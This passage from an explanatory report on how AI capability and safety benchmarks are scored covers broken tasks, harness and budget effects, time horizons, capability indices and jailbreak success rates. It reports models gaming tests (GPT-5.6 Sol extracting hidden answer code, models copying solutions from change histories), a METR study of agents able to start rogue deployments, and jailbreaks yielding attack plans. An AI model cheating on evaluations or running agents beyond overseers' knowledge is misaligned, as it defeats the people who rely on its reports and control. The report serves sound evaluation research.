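OpenAI then recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, but later judged about 30% of its tasks to be broken as well. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks had meanwhile risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If every broken task rejected correct work, a model could pass only about 70% by solving tasks correctly. Some broken tasks must therefore be passable, or some models must have obtained answers by other means. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped the test after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' change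 histories.

A task set can also shrink over time. FrontierMath Erdős, from the research organisation Epoch AI, contains 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied, all unsolved in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of them, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). These solutions may enter the training data of later models, so Epoch AI proposes to filter out conjectures solved before a model's training cutoff and compare all models on the rest. If it filtered out all 17, GPT-6 Astra's official score would fall from 2 of 68 to 0 of 51, because the 17 include both conjectures it solved.

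### Full and partial credit

Let sᵢ, between 0 and 1, be a model's score on task i out of N tasks. The two scoring rules used for OSWorld 2.0 are

partial = 100 × (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N)/N

binary = 100 × (number of tasks with sᵢ = 1)/N.

Tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average. An agent that passed 26 of 27 equally weighted checkpoints on every task would score 96% under the partial rule and zero under the binary rule. The table shows both scores for four models, the last from *Qwen-CUA* (2026).

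| Model | Binary | Partial |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% |
| Qwen-CUA-Max | 21.2% | 53.3% |

Opus 4.8 scored 20.6% and GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6%, a gap of 52 points. Using Opus 4.8's partial score instead cuts the gap by 34 points, to 18. Those 18 points reflect differences between the models, but also differences in the task set, the release and the test settings.

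The rule can also reverse a ranking. Opus 4.7 beats GPT-5.5 by five points on the binary score, which counts only finished tasks, but trails it slightly on partial credit. Someone who wants an expense claim filed needs the binary score, which is the benchmark's primary metric. Partial credit is better for tracking early progress, since it distinguishes an agent that nearly finished from one that never started.

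Partial credit can depend on the grader too. Model-based grading contributes 11.5% of the total score on OSWorld 2.0. The original evaluation used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the grader, whereas *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) used one Qwen model as both agent and grader.

Even the 20.6% has an unclear denominator. No whole number of tasks out of 108 gives that figure, since 22 tasks would be 20.4% and 23 would be 21.3%. The researchers may have left out a run without a valid score, which would make it 22 out of 107, or averaged several runs.

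### What to do with cheating

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that it completes with a 50% success rate. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with its standard agent harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

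| How METR counts a cheating attempt | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its standard rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

A plain success rate follows the same order. With n runs, s honest successes and c cheating runs, the three rules give

s/n, s/(n − c) and (s + c)/n.

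If a model succeeds honestly in 8 of 20 runs and cheats in 6, its score is 40% when the cheating runs count as failures, 57% when they are discarded, and 70% when they count as successes. The counting rule had a far larger effect on METR's time horizon estimate, because discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that determine the horizon.

Counting cheating as failure is the most defensible default, because the model has not shown that it can do the task. But this may understate the model's ability, because it might have succeeded without cheating. Excluding the runs in which the model cheated assumes that it would have done as well on them as on the others, which is doubtful if it cheats mainly on hard tasks. Counting those runs as successes measures the model's ability to pass by any means, including cheating. METR considers none of its three figures a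 robust measurement.

All three rules also depend on someone noticing the cheating, because an undetected case counts as an honest success. FrontierMath Erdős reduces this problem by checking each proof in a separate sealed environment that the model cannot alter. METR believes that prompts and the exact wording of instructions can affect the cheating rate, so two testers using the same rule could still get different results.

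### The model and its harness

A model's name does not always identify what the tester ran. In OpenAI's launch table, the ExploitGym score for Claude Fable 5 comes from Mythos, which OpenAI describes as Fable with fewer safeguards. Epoch AI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI says the GPT-5.6 Sol in ordinary ChatGPT conversations differs slightly from the one available to programmers.

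The harness can affect a score more than the version does. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu et al., 2026) cites an older model that scored 63.7 with one harness and 48.8 with another on the same knowledge test. A much larger gap appeared in September 2026 on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules and goals a model has to work out for itself.

ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, reports results from two of its own harnesses in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Under the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the visible notes it selects. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and summarises long conversations (compaction). "Effort" in the table is a setting that controls how much the model reasons.

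| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The widely quoted scores of 62.7% and 99.9% come from different effort levels. At the same effort level, the Provider Adapter adds 36 to 80 points. Both scores measure how efficiently a model uses its actions compared with people, not simply the share of games solved.

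OpenAI's launch table compares Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that the 7.8% came from the Standard harness, and that TNW had itself repeated the comparison without that caveat. Under the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is about 8 times Sol's score instead of 13.

OpenAI's table also reports each model's maximum score at any effort level. Picking the best of several noisy results inflates a score. If a model's true score were 50% at all six effort levels and each measurement had an independent standard error of 5 points, the highest of the six would average about 56%. A developer that tested the same model at only one setting would average 50%.

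### Budgets in turns, steps and dollars

An evaluation score depends partly on the budget for each attempt, because an attempt that runs out of budget counts as a failure. OpenAI built a test from 20 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. GPT-6 Astra scored 39.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%. In a footnote, OpenAI attributes Sol's low score to a limit of 300 turns and says that Sol scored 11.5% at similar settings when it ran into fewer limits. Using that figure, Astra's score is about 3.4 times Sol's, rather than about 7 times.

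Two agents with the same nominal budget may be able to do different amounts of work. OSWorld 2.0 allowed 500 steps per task, but in some runs a model could make several tool calls in one step. Opus 4.8 averaged 482 calls in 103 steps with this option and 190 calls in 190 steps without it. Its binary score was 20.6% with the option and 18.5% without it.

How much a dollar budget allows depends on the price list. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave each model one attempt per conjecture, limited to $300 and 72 hours. OpenAI had not yet published prices for GPT-6 Astra, so Adamczewski and Bloom measured its spending at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, which turned out to be about half of Astra's. Astra disproved a third conjecture within the $300 limit at Sol's prices, but the attempt cost $405 at its own. They therefore excluded that result, which lowered Astra's score from 3 of 68 (4.4%)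 to 2 (2.9%).

The correction is imperfect because Astra could see an overstated figure for its remaining budget, and may have paced its work differently than it would have with the true one. If the price were later halved, the third solution would also come within $300 with no change in the model. Publishing token counts and working time alongside the cost lets readers tell whether a score rose because the model improved or because its price fell.

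### One attempt or several

Suppose that a model succeeds on a task with probability p and that its attempts are independent. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success, known as pass@k, is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

The chance that all k attempts succeed is p^k. If p is 30%, the chance of at least one success in five attempts is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83.2%, while the chance that all five succeed is 0.3⁵, or 0.24%. The first figure matters when one success is enough, as for an attacker who can keep trying, and the second when every attempt must succeed, as for a company that wants an agent to pay its invoices every day.

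The formula applies to one task with a known p. It fails when someone puts in the average score from a whole benchmark, because tasks differ in difficulty. If a model has a 30% chance on every task, its score with five attempts will be about 83%. If it always solves 30% of the tasks and never solves the rest, its score will be 30% however often it tries. Both models score 30% with one attempt. In general, with pᵢ as the chance of success on task i,

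average pass@k = (1/N) × Σ[1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k],

which is never higher than the value for the average p. Across the task set, attempts are not independent, because a failure is a sign that the task is hard for this model and that the next attempt will probably fail too.

Results on SRE-Bench, which tests whether models can work out what a program does without its source code, show how large the error can be. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of tasks in one attempt. If all tasks were equally difficult and attempts were independent, it would have solved 96.2% within four attempts, but it solved 68.7%. Those two results would fit a model that solves about 69% of the tasks on roughly four in five attempts and never solves the others. Astra's score rose from 88.0% with one attempt to 99.2% with four, so its lead over Sol went from 32 points to 31.

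The Erdős conjectures were even more uneven. After the official run, Epoch AI made further attempts with Astra, some with larger budgets and different settings. Across all attempts the model solved five conjectures at least once:

| Conjecture | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| No. 74 | 6 of 6 |
| No. 126 | 4 of 4 |
| No. 1 | 2 of 4 |
| No. 548 | 1 of 3 |
| No. 571 | 1 of 3 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 |

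That is 14 successes in 192 attempts, or 7.3%. If every attempt had that chance of success, six out of six attempts on a given conjecture would succeed less than once in six million times.

The five solutions cost over $220,000 in computing across all attempts, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) stresses that the five are not a benchmark score, because the budgets and numbers of attempts varied. Astra solved two of the 68 problems in one attempt under a fixed limit, and five when given much more money and several tries. A competitor's single-attempt score is comparable only with the score of two.

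### Sampling error and grouped tasks

Suppose that one model completes a network range like AISI's in 3 of 10 runs and another completes it in 6 of 10. The second success rate is twice the first, but the Wilson intervals are wide:

| Completed runs | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 30% | 10.8% to 60.3% |
| 6 of 10 | 60% | 31.3% to 83.2% |

If the two models were equally good and had nine successes between them, a gap of at least three runs in either direction would occur about 37% of the time. The result is therefore weak evidence that the second model is better. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, a tester would need about 42 runs of each model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

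More runs on the same range would reduce uncertainty only about how often each model completes that network. Another network might suit the first model better, so a tester who wants to generalise needs more ranges as well as more runs.

The Erdős results show why the two kinds of uncertainty need separate treatment. Astra's score of two out of 68 has a Wilson interval of 0.8% to 10.1%, and the four models that solved nothing have an interval of 0% to 5.3%. These intervals overlap as estimates of how the models would do on similar conjectures more widely. But Astra solved conjectures 74 and 126 in all ten of its attempts, each for less than $300, so luck in a single attempt is a poor explanation for its success on those two. The other models had only one official attempt at each, and a fairer comparison would give them as many attempts as Astra.

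Readers also need to know what an error bar represents. Epoch AI's bars show one standard error in each direction, where

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n).

For Astra, this is about 2 points, giving a range of 0.9% to 5.0%. When the sample is large, an error bar of one standard error covers the true value only about 68% of the time, so it looks more precise than a 95% interval from the same data.

Both formulas assume independent tasks, but benchmarks often contain groups of related ones. Three of the 68 conjectures concern the same question, the minimum number of colours needed to colour a plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a colour. The candidate answers are 5, 6 and 7. Proving one would disprove the other two, so one discovery could add three successes, or 4.4 percentage points. Another seven problems concern Sidon sets (sets of numbers whose pairwise sums are all different),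 and Adamczewski and Bloom concede that one new insight might settle all seven, though they would find that surprising.

If tasks come in groups of m and results within a group have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of independent tasks is roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

If 100 tasks come in groups of five with a correlation of 0.5 within each group, they provide as much information as about 33 independent tasks, and the standard error is 1.7 times as large as the one from the simple formula, which assumes independence. Repeated runs of one task also form a group, so five attempts at each of 100 tasks provide less information about a model's general ability than one attempt at each of 500 different tasks.

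### Identical conditions or each model's best

ARC Prize defends its Standard harness as a minimal interface that is the same for every provider. If each developer supplies its own harness, a gap between two scores may reflect how much work went into the software around the model. Strands Agents, a vendor of agent software, claims to have reached 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3 with Claude Opus 5, whose official score is about 30%. The claim needs independent confirmation. If it is right, a better harness can almost close the gap between Opus 5 and Astra, and scores on the leaderboard for developers' best efforts would differ little.

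The opposing argument is that identical conditions can affect models unequally. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation grew too long. OpenAI trains its models to keep that reasoning and runs them that way in its products. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. A customer who uses Sol in OpenAI's products would learn more from the 38.3% score.

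OpenAI benefits from settings that favour its models, but its explanation is specific enough for others to test, and ARC Prize's results for Astra are consistent with it. Those results do not show that every model would gain as much. A fair comparison of best performance would let every developer adapt the harness, with the same budget and the same access to practice tasks. It would also need to prohibit features written specifically for the benchmark, because otherwise the test would partly measure preparation.

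Which condition comes first should depend on the purpose of the test. Buyers who want to compare models before building their own software around them need identical conditions. A safety institute that wants to know whether a model could carry out a dangerous attack needs the model's best performance, because a weak harness could make a capable model look harmless. AISI sought best performance in July when it switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. ARC Prize now plans to publish both results, clearly labeled, which costs more but lets readers see how much of a score depends on the harness. Developers could do the same for other benchmarks by running their models once under a shared harness and once under their own. They could also publish how many settings they tried before choosing the best.

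## Can results from different capability tests be put on one scale?

A model that scores 40% on one test may be more capable than a model that scores 60% on another, because the first test may be harder. Comparing the two models requires something the tests share. METR uses the time a skilled person needs for each task, and Epoch AI uses the models that were run on more than one test. Artificial Analysis instead averages the percentages, and developers sort their models into levels of danger.

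### METR's time horizon

METR measures a task's difficulty in hours of human work. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks, then takes the geometric mean of their successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as √(1 × 4) = 2 hours. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or times from its own quality checks.

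The model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve to its success rate. The formula in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) can be written as

p(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the human time for the task, p(t) is the chance of success, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. For 80%, (t/h)^β has to equal 1/4, which gives

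80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β).

*Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes (4 hours 49 minutes) on METR's original suite of tasks. METR put the model's 80% horizon at 27 minutes. These figures imply a β of about 0.58, and success rates of about 72% on one-hour tasks and 43% on eight-hour tasks. Comparing one model's 50% horizon with another's 80% horizon could therefore give an answer that is wrong by a factor of ten.

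Even at the length of its 50% horizon, a model may always succeed on some tasks and always fail on others. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours, and someone who already knew the project might be much faster. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can work alone.

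### How firm are the hours?

In a note for METR (2026), one of the method's main developers complained that many people overstate its precision. A correction soon afterwards showed how much the results can depend on the curve fitting. Until 3 March 2026, METR's procedure mistakenly penalized steep curves. This flattened the curves, which raised strong models' 50% horizons and lowered 80% horizons. Removing the penalty cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, so figures from before and after that date do not belong in the same ranking.

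A model's 50% horizon can fall when its results improve. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The perfect record on short tasks made the curve steeper, so it crossed 50% at a shorter task length. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

The current suite has few long tasks. Of its 228 tasks, 31 take eight hours or more, and none takes more than 30. METR timed people on only five of those 31. METR already called the suite "nearly saturated" in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). In May, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. With so few long tasks, a single decision can largely determine the estimate, as METR's three values for GPT-5.6 Sol showed.

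The human times are uncertain too. METR calculates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The longest times in a noisy set are probably overestimates, which inflates the horizons of the best models. Correcting for this might lower Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon by 25% to 40%, but METR says the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

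The time horizon works best for comparing models on the same version of the suite, at the same success rate. Changing the version can alter even large differences:

| 50% horizon, in minutes | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 |
| Ratio of GPT-5 to GPT-4 | 16 | 59 |

Both columns predate the March correction. METR attributes the changes mainly to the different tasks and to chance, and a small share to new test software. The new suite also shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

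Critics object that METR's time horizons depend too heavily on a few tasks. According to *How to game the METR plot*, the leading models of 2025 had horizons of one to four hours, a range with only 14 tasks. The topics of those tasks are public, so a developer could train for them, perhaps by accident. METR has partly checked this by leaving out the tasks with public statements and solutions, which usually changes a 50% horizon by 5% to 10%. For Opus 4.6, it cut the horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because the model did very well on a handful of public research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks.

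In a reply to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, one of the paper's authors conceded that the time-horizon metric uses data inefficiently. The team chose it because people can interpret it, and made about as few tasks as it could while keeping acceptable error bars. This explanation addresses the suspicion of cheating better than the complaint about the small number of tasks. A few tasks can decide which of two similar models ranks higher, but they cannot explain the long trend, since Opus 4.6's horizon is about 200 times that of the first GPT-4.

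METR's time horizons, measured in hours, are hard to apply to other kinds of work. Its tasks come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity. In other fields, METR found that horizons grew at similar rates but differed in length, and it expects them to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. Agents also do much worse when people judge the work as a whole than when an automatic test scores it. Programming and legal research tasks that each take a person two hours may therefore differ greatly in difficulty for a model.

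### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) needs no human times. It borrows from item response theory, a method that examiners developed to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score of model m on benchmark b as

expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−α_b(C_m − D_b))).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the slope, which sets how sharply scores rise with capability. Epoch AI estimates all three together from the scores alone. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

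Solving the equation for C shows how the index compares models that have no test in common:

C = D + ln(s/(1 − s))/α,

where s is the model's score. WeirdML, a machine-learning benchmark, and ARC-AGI, a puzzle test, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model that scores 39% on WeirdML has a capability of about 140, and a different model that scores 72% on ARC-AGI has about 150. This works only if enough other models took both tests, directly or through a chain of further tests, to put the two difficulties on one scale. In practice Epoch AI combines several scores for each model and reports a 90% credible interval, the range that has a 90% probability of containing the capability if the statistical model is right.

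Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 because the test scores alone don't determine the scale's zero point or unit. Adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged, and so would doubling them all and halving the slopes. One point is a twentieth of the gap between those two models, and a score of 150 is meaningful only in comparison with another model's score.

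How much a one-point gain on the scale changes a test's expected score depends on that test's slope. Raising the expected score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 points for WeirdML but only 13 for ARC-AGI. Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so a ten-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on it, but that doesn't mean it is equally useful or dangerous.

The index supports comparisons between models years apart, when no single benchmark is hard enough for the newer one and easy enough for the older one. It is weaker at separating close rivals. In a table with results to August 2026, Epoch AI gives these values:

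| Model | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 161.6 | 158.9 to 164.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 161.1 | 158.7 to 164.4 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | 153.0 to 157.2 |

The first four are too close to rank with confidence, but all are clearly ahead of GPT-5.2 Pro, which came out in December 2025.

### What missing results do to the index

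Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, because scores near either end are weak evidence of how capable a model is. A model that meets this rule can still have a very uncertain position. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, for example, has an ECI of 143.8 with an interval from 140.5 to 157.8. That interval extends from below Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score to above GPT-5's.

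Results missing for reasons unrelated to the scores mainly widen the interval, but withholding a model's worst results raises the estimate. Suppose a developer runs eight equally informative benchmarks, chance moves each result by the equivalent of five ECI points (one standard deviation), and the developer publishes only the best four. The average of those four would overstate the model by about 3.6 points. The leading ECI has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so this error would equal about three months of progress. The interval would not reflect it, because the formula has no term for selective withholding of scores.

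Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges that developers may choose flattering results to report. Epoch AI runs some tests itself and collects others from independent leaderboards, which publish results good or bad. This reduces the bias most for models with many independent scores. It does not help when a developer has trained its model to do well on the benchmarks, and Epoch AI concedes that it may overestimate such models.

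A deeper objection is that one number cannot describe abilities that vary independently. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) argues that aggregate scores depend on the benchmark as well as the system, and do not show what the system can or cannot do. Epoch AI compares the ECI to an IQ test, which summarises a broad ability, and says that specialised models may score low despite being very capable in their field. It also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, so a model can have a mathematics ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155. These indices answer much of the objection for readers who check them, but a ranking by the general index hides such differences.

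Two indices with the same name may not share a scale. Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's method for its own safety evaluations, according to a page of notes titled *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Few results connect the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so scores from the two versions are not directly comparable.

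### Converting ECI points into hours

Epoch AI offers a rough conversion to METR's unit. When it launched the index, a gain of five points appeared to correspond to a doubling of the time horizon, or

H₂/H₁ = 2^((C₂ − C₁)/5).

The table applies this rule to models that both organisations have measured, using METR's values from January 2026, before the correction.

| Comparison | Gain in ECI points | Horizon ratio from the rule | METR's ratio |
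|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) to GPT-5 | 23.8 | 27 | 61 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to GPT-5 | 8.2 | 3.1 | 3.6 |
| GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

The rule predicts the ratio well for the second pair and badly for the first, although GPT-4's ECI is so uncertain that the predicted ratio could be anywhere from 16 to 57. In the third pair, the ECI rates the two models as equal, while METR's estimate is higher for Opus 4.5. These results need not conflict, because METR's intervals for the two models overlap widely and the ECI also covers subjects that METR does not test.

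At 14 points a year, the rule implies that time horizons double every 130 days. That is close to METR's 131 days for models since 2023 but much slower than its 89 days for those since 2024. The conversion is useful for checking whether two long trends roughly agree, but using it to assign a time horizon to a model that METR has not tested would be a mistake.

### A weighted average

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index has a simpler formula:

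index = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_n s_n,

where each s is a score and the weights w add up to 100%. Version 4.3 gives 30% to agents, 20% to coding, 30% to general tests and 20% to scientific reasoning. The formula takes no account of difficulty, so replacing a test with a harder one lowers every model's index even if no model has changed.

GPT-6 Astra scored 61.2 on version 4.1.1, according to noze, and 53 on version 4.3, according to Artificial Analysis. The other models in the comparison fell further:

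| Model | Version 4.1.1 | Version 4.3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.7 | 53 | −13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63.1 | 51 | −12 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 62.1 | 50 | −12 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61.2 | 53 | −8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.9 | 47 | −14 |

Astra rose from fourth place to joint first even though its score fell by eight points. Two updates contributed to this. Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 4.2 on 4 September with tests such as GDP.pdf, in which models answer questions about long professional documents. Version 4.3 then added a harder set of coding tasks and a new test of office automation.

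Astra had the highest score on GDP.pdf, at only 33.2%. The test has a weight of 10%, so it adds 3.3 points to Astra's index. If it had replaced a test on which Astra scored 80%, that change alone would have lowered the index by 4.7 points. The ECI would instead assign the new test a higher difficulty, and its estimate of Astra's capability could stay the same.

The average also mixes scoring rules. GDP.pdf gives credit only if an answer meets every criterion, while the office test gives partial credit but scores a task as zero if the agent breaks a safety rule. Astra scored 68.5% on the office test but fully completed only 41.6% of the tasks. Using the completion rate instead would lower its index by 1.3 points, enough to matter when two models tie at 53. Refusals also affect the index. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, Opus 4.8 stood in for Fable 5 on about 8% of the tasks.

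The main criticism of such an index is that its weights are a matter of choice. Astra does better than Fable 5.1 on the coding tasks from Terminal-Bench, and Fable 5.1 does better on SciCode, a scientific programming test. Moving weight from one test to the other would break their tie. Artificial Analysis publishes the weights, so readers can apply their own. It also runs the tests itself, which leaves less room for selective reporting, and 45% of the weight is now on tests with private questions or answers. Artificial Analysis says it updates the index to keep it hard and close to real work. That is a good reason to change the tests, but readers should then compare scores only within a version. Rerunning a few older models on each new version would let readers link scores across versions.

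### Developers' own risk levels

Developers also sort models by how dangerous their capabilities are, and use these levels to decide which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical, for each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. Anthropic uses CB-1 and CB-2 for chemical and biological weapons. The table paraphrases the thresholds for those weapons. OpenAI's come from the 2025 version of its framework.

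| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Lower level | High: gives novices meaningful help to create a known biological or chemical threat | CB-1: significantly helps people with a basic technical background to make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage |
| Upper level | Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering process without people | CB-2: significantly helps a threat actor to make and use weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19 |

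The two lower levels look similar, but "novice" and "basic technical background" may describe different people, and each company judges for itself whether help is "meaningful" or "significant". The upper levels differ more. A model that helped an expert design a new agent as dangerous as anthrax could reach Critical but not CB-2 if the agent could not do more damage than COVID-19. A model that ran a laboratory process from start to finish could also reach Critical because of its autonomy, which Anthropic's threshold does not mention.

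Labels for different dangers are even harder to compare. OpenAI rates Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, citing its ability to find and exploit previously unknown flaws. This rating cannot be compared with a CB level, because CB levels do not cover hacking. Critical also does not correspond to a particular test score. Without its production safeguards, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but 42.4% on the similar ExploitGym.

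A developer may also assign a level out of caution, without having shown that the model has the ability. When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it treated the system as High in biology, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the system met the threshold. Another company with the same evidence could have waited to assign that level, and its model would have looked safer. Even when the evidence is clear, the levels only rank models, so averaging them has the same problem as adding up severity grades for incidents or jailbreaks.

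The levels can be used to compare a developer's successive models, as long as the framework and the standard of evidence stay the same. Their main weakness for comparisons across companies is that each company writes its own thresholds, runs most of the tests and decides whether its model has crossed them. Developers can reply that they designed the levels to trigger their own safeguards, and that a threshold can do this well without matching anyone else's. That is fair, but regulators still can't use the levels to compare two companies. There appears to be no published conversion between OpenAI's levels and Anthropic's.

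An outside evaluator can make results easier to compare by asking the same question about every company. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of internal agents at four developers, which asked whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without people's knowledge or permission. METR concluded that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal one, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation by the company. All four developers were judged by the same evaluator using the same definition, but METR stated its conclusion for the group, so it does not show which company's models came closest.

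## How should safety tests and jailbreaks be counted?

Developers' risk levels describe what a model could do if nothing held it back. Safety tests measure how well its safeguards hold. Many use jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get it to break its safety rules. The usual result is the attack success rate:

attack success rate = successful attempts / all attempts.

"Attempt" and "success" both need a definition. An attempt may be one message or several hours of work, and a person or another model has to judge whether the answer was harmful enough to count as a success.

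### One test, five rates

In a hypothetical test, ten attackers try to jailbreak models A and B. Each attacker has ten harmful goals and holds two conversations about each. A conversation contains five different prompts, each sent twice because a model may answer the same prompt differently each time.

| What adds one to the count | Total per model | Successes, A | Successes, B | Which looks worse |
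|---|---|---|---|---|
| An attempt (one message) | 2,000 | 120 (6%) | 40 (2%) | A |
| A prompt that works at least once | 1,000 | 70 (7%) | 40 (4%) | A |
| A conversation with a success | 200 | 16 (8%) | 36 (18%) | B |
| A harmful goal achieved | 100 | 8 (8%) | 30 (30%) | B |
| An attacker who achieves any goal | 10 | 2 (20%) | 9 (90%) | B |

A breaks repeatedly on eight goals that belong to two attackers, while B breaks rarely but on many goals. A developer who wants to know how many harmful answers its filters must catch needs the rate per attempt. Someone worried about a determined attacker needs the last row, but the 90% there depends on each attacker having 200 tries. A company that suspends accounts after 20 suspicious messages would stop most of those attackers before they used all 200 tries.

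Real results differ as much depending on what is counted. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI safeguards, runs public competitions in which people try to break anonymised models. In one set of totals, its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists 157,308 breaks in 5.7 million attempts (2.8%), counting each user message as an attempt. Of the 4,508 participants, 1,179 (26%) achieved at least one break. If every message had a 2.8% chance of success, a person who sent 100 would succeed at least once 94% of the time. Participants sent over 1,200 messages on average, yet almost three quarters of them never succeeded. Either a minority of skilled people produced most of the breaks, or many participants gave up after a few messages.

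Two figures for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL show how a change of unit can look like a change in safety. In a November competition, 11.4% of attempts to break the model succeeded. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that in Gray Swan's test of prompt injection, attackers compromised it 94.3% of the time "within 15 attacks". Fifteen independent attempts at 11.4% each would succeed at least once 84% of the time, so the change of unit alone could explain most of the gap. This is only a rough conversion because the tests also use different attacks.

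Whether a model passes a safety test can depend on whether the unit is the first request or the whole effort to get past its refusals. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US federal government, secretly tested Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini in 2026. Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock* reports that all four refused at first, but each produced a viable attack plan in under 12 hours. The attack success rate was therefore 0 of 4 on the first request and 4 of 4 over the investigators' whole effort. GAO did not disclose which platform was which, and it gave two platforms one scenario and two another, so the results can't be used to rank the companies.

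### Counting jailbreaks by what they cost

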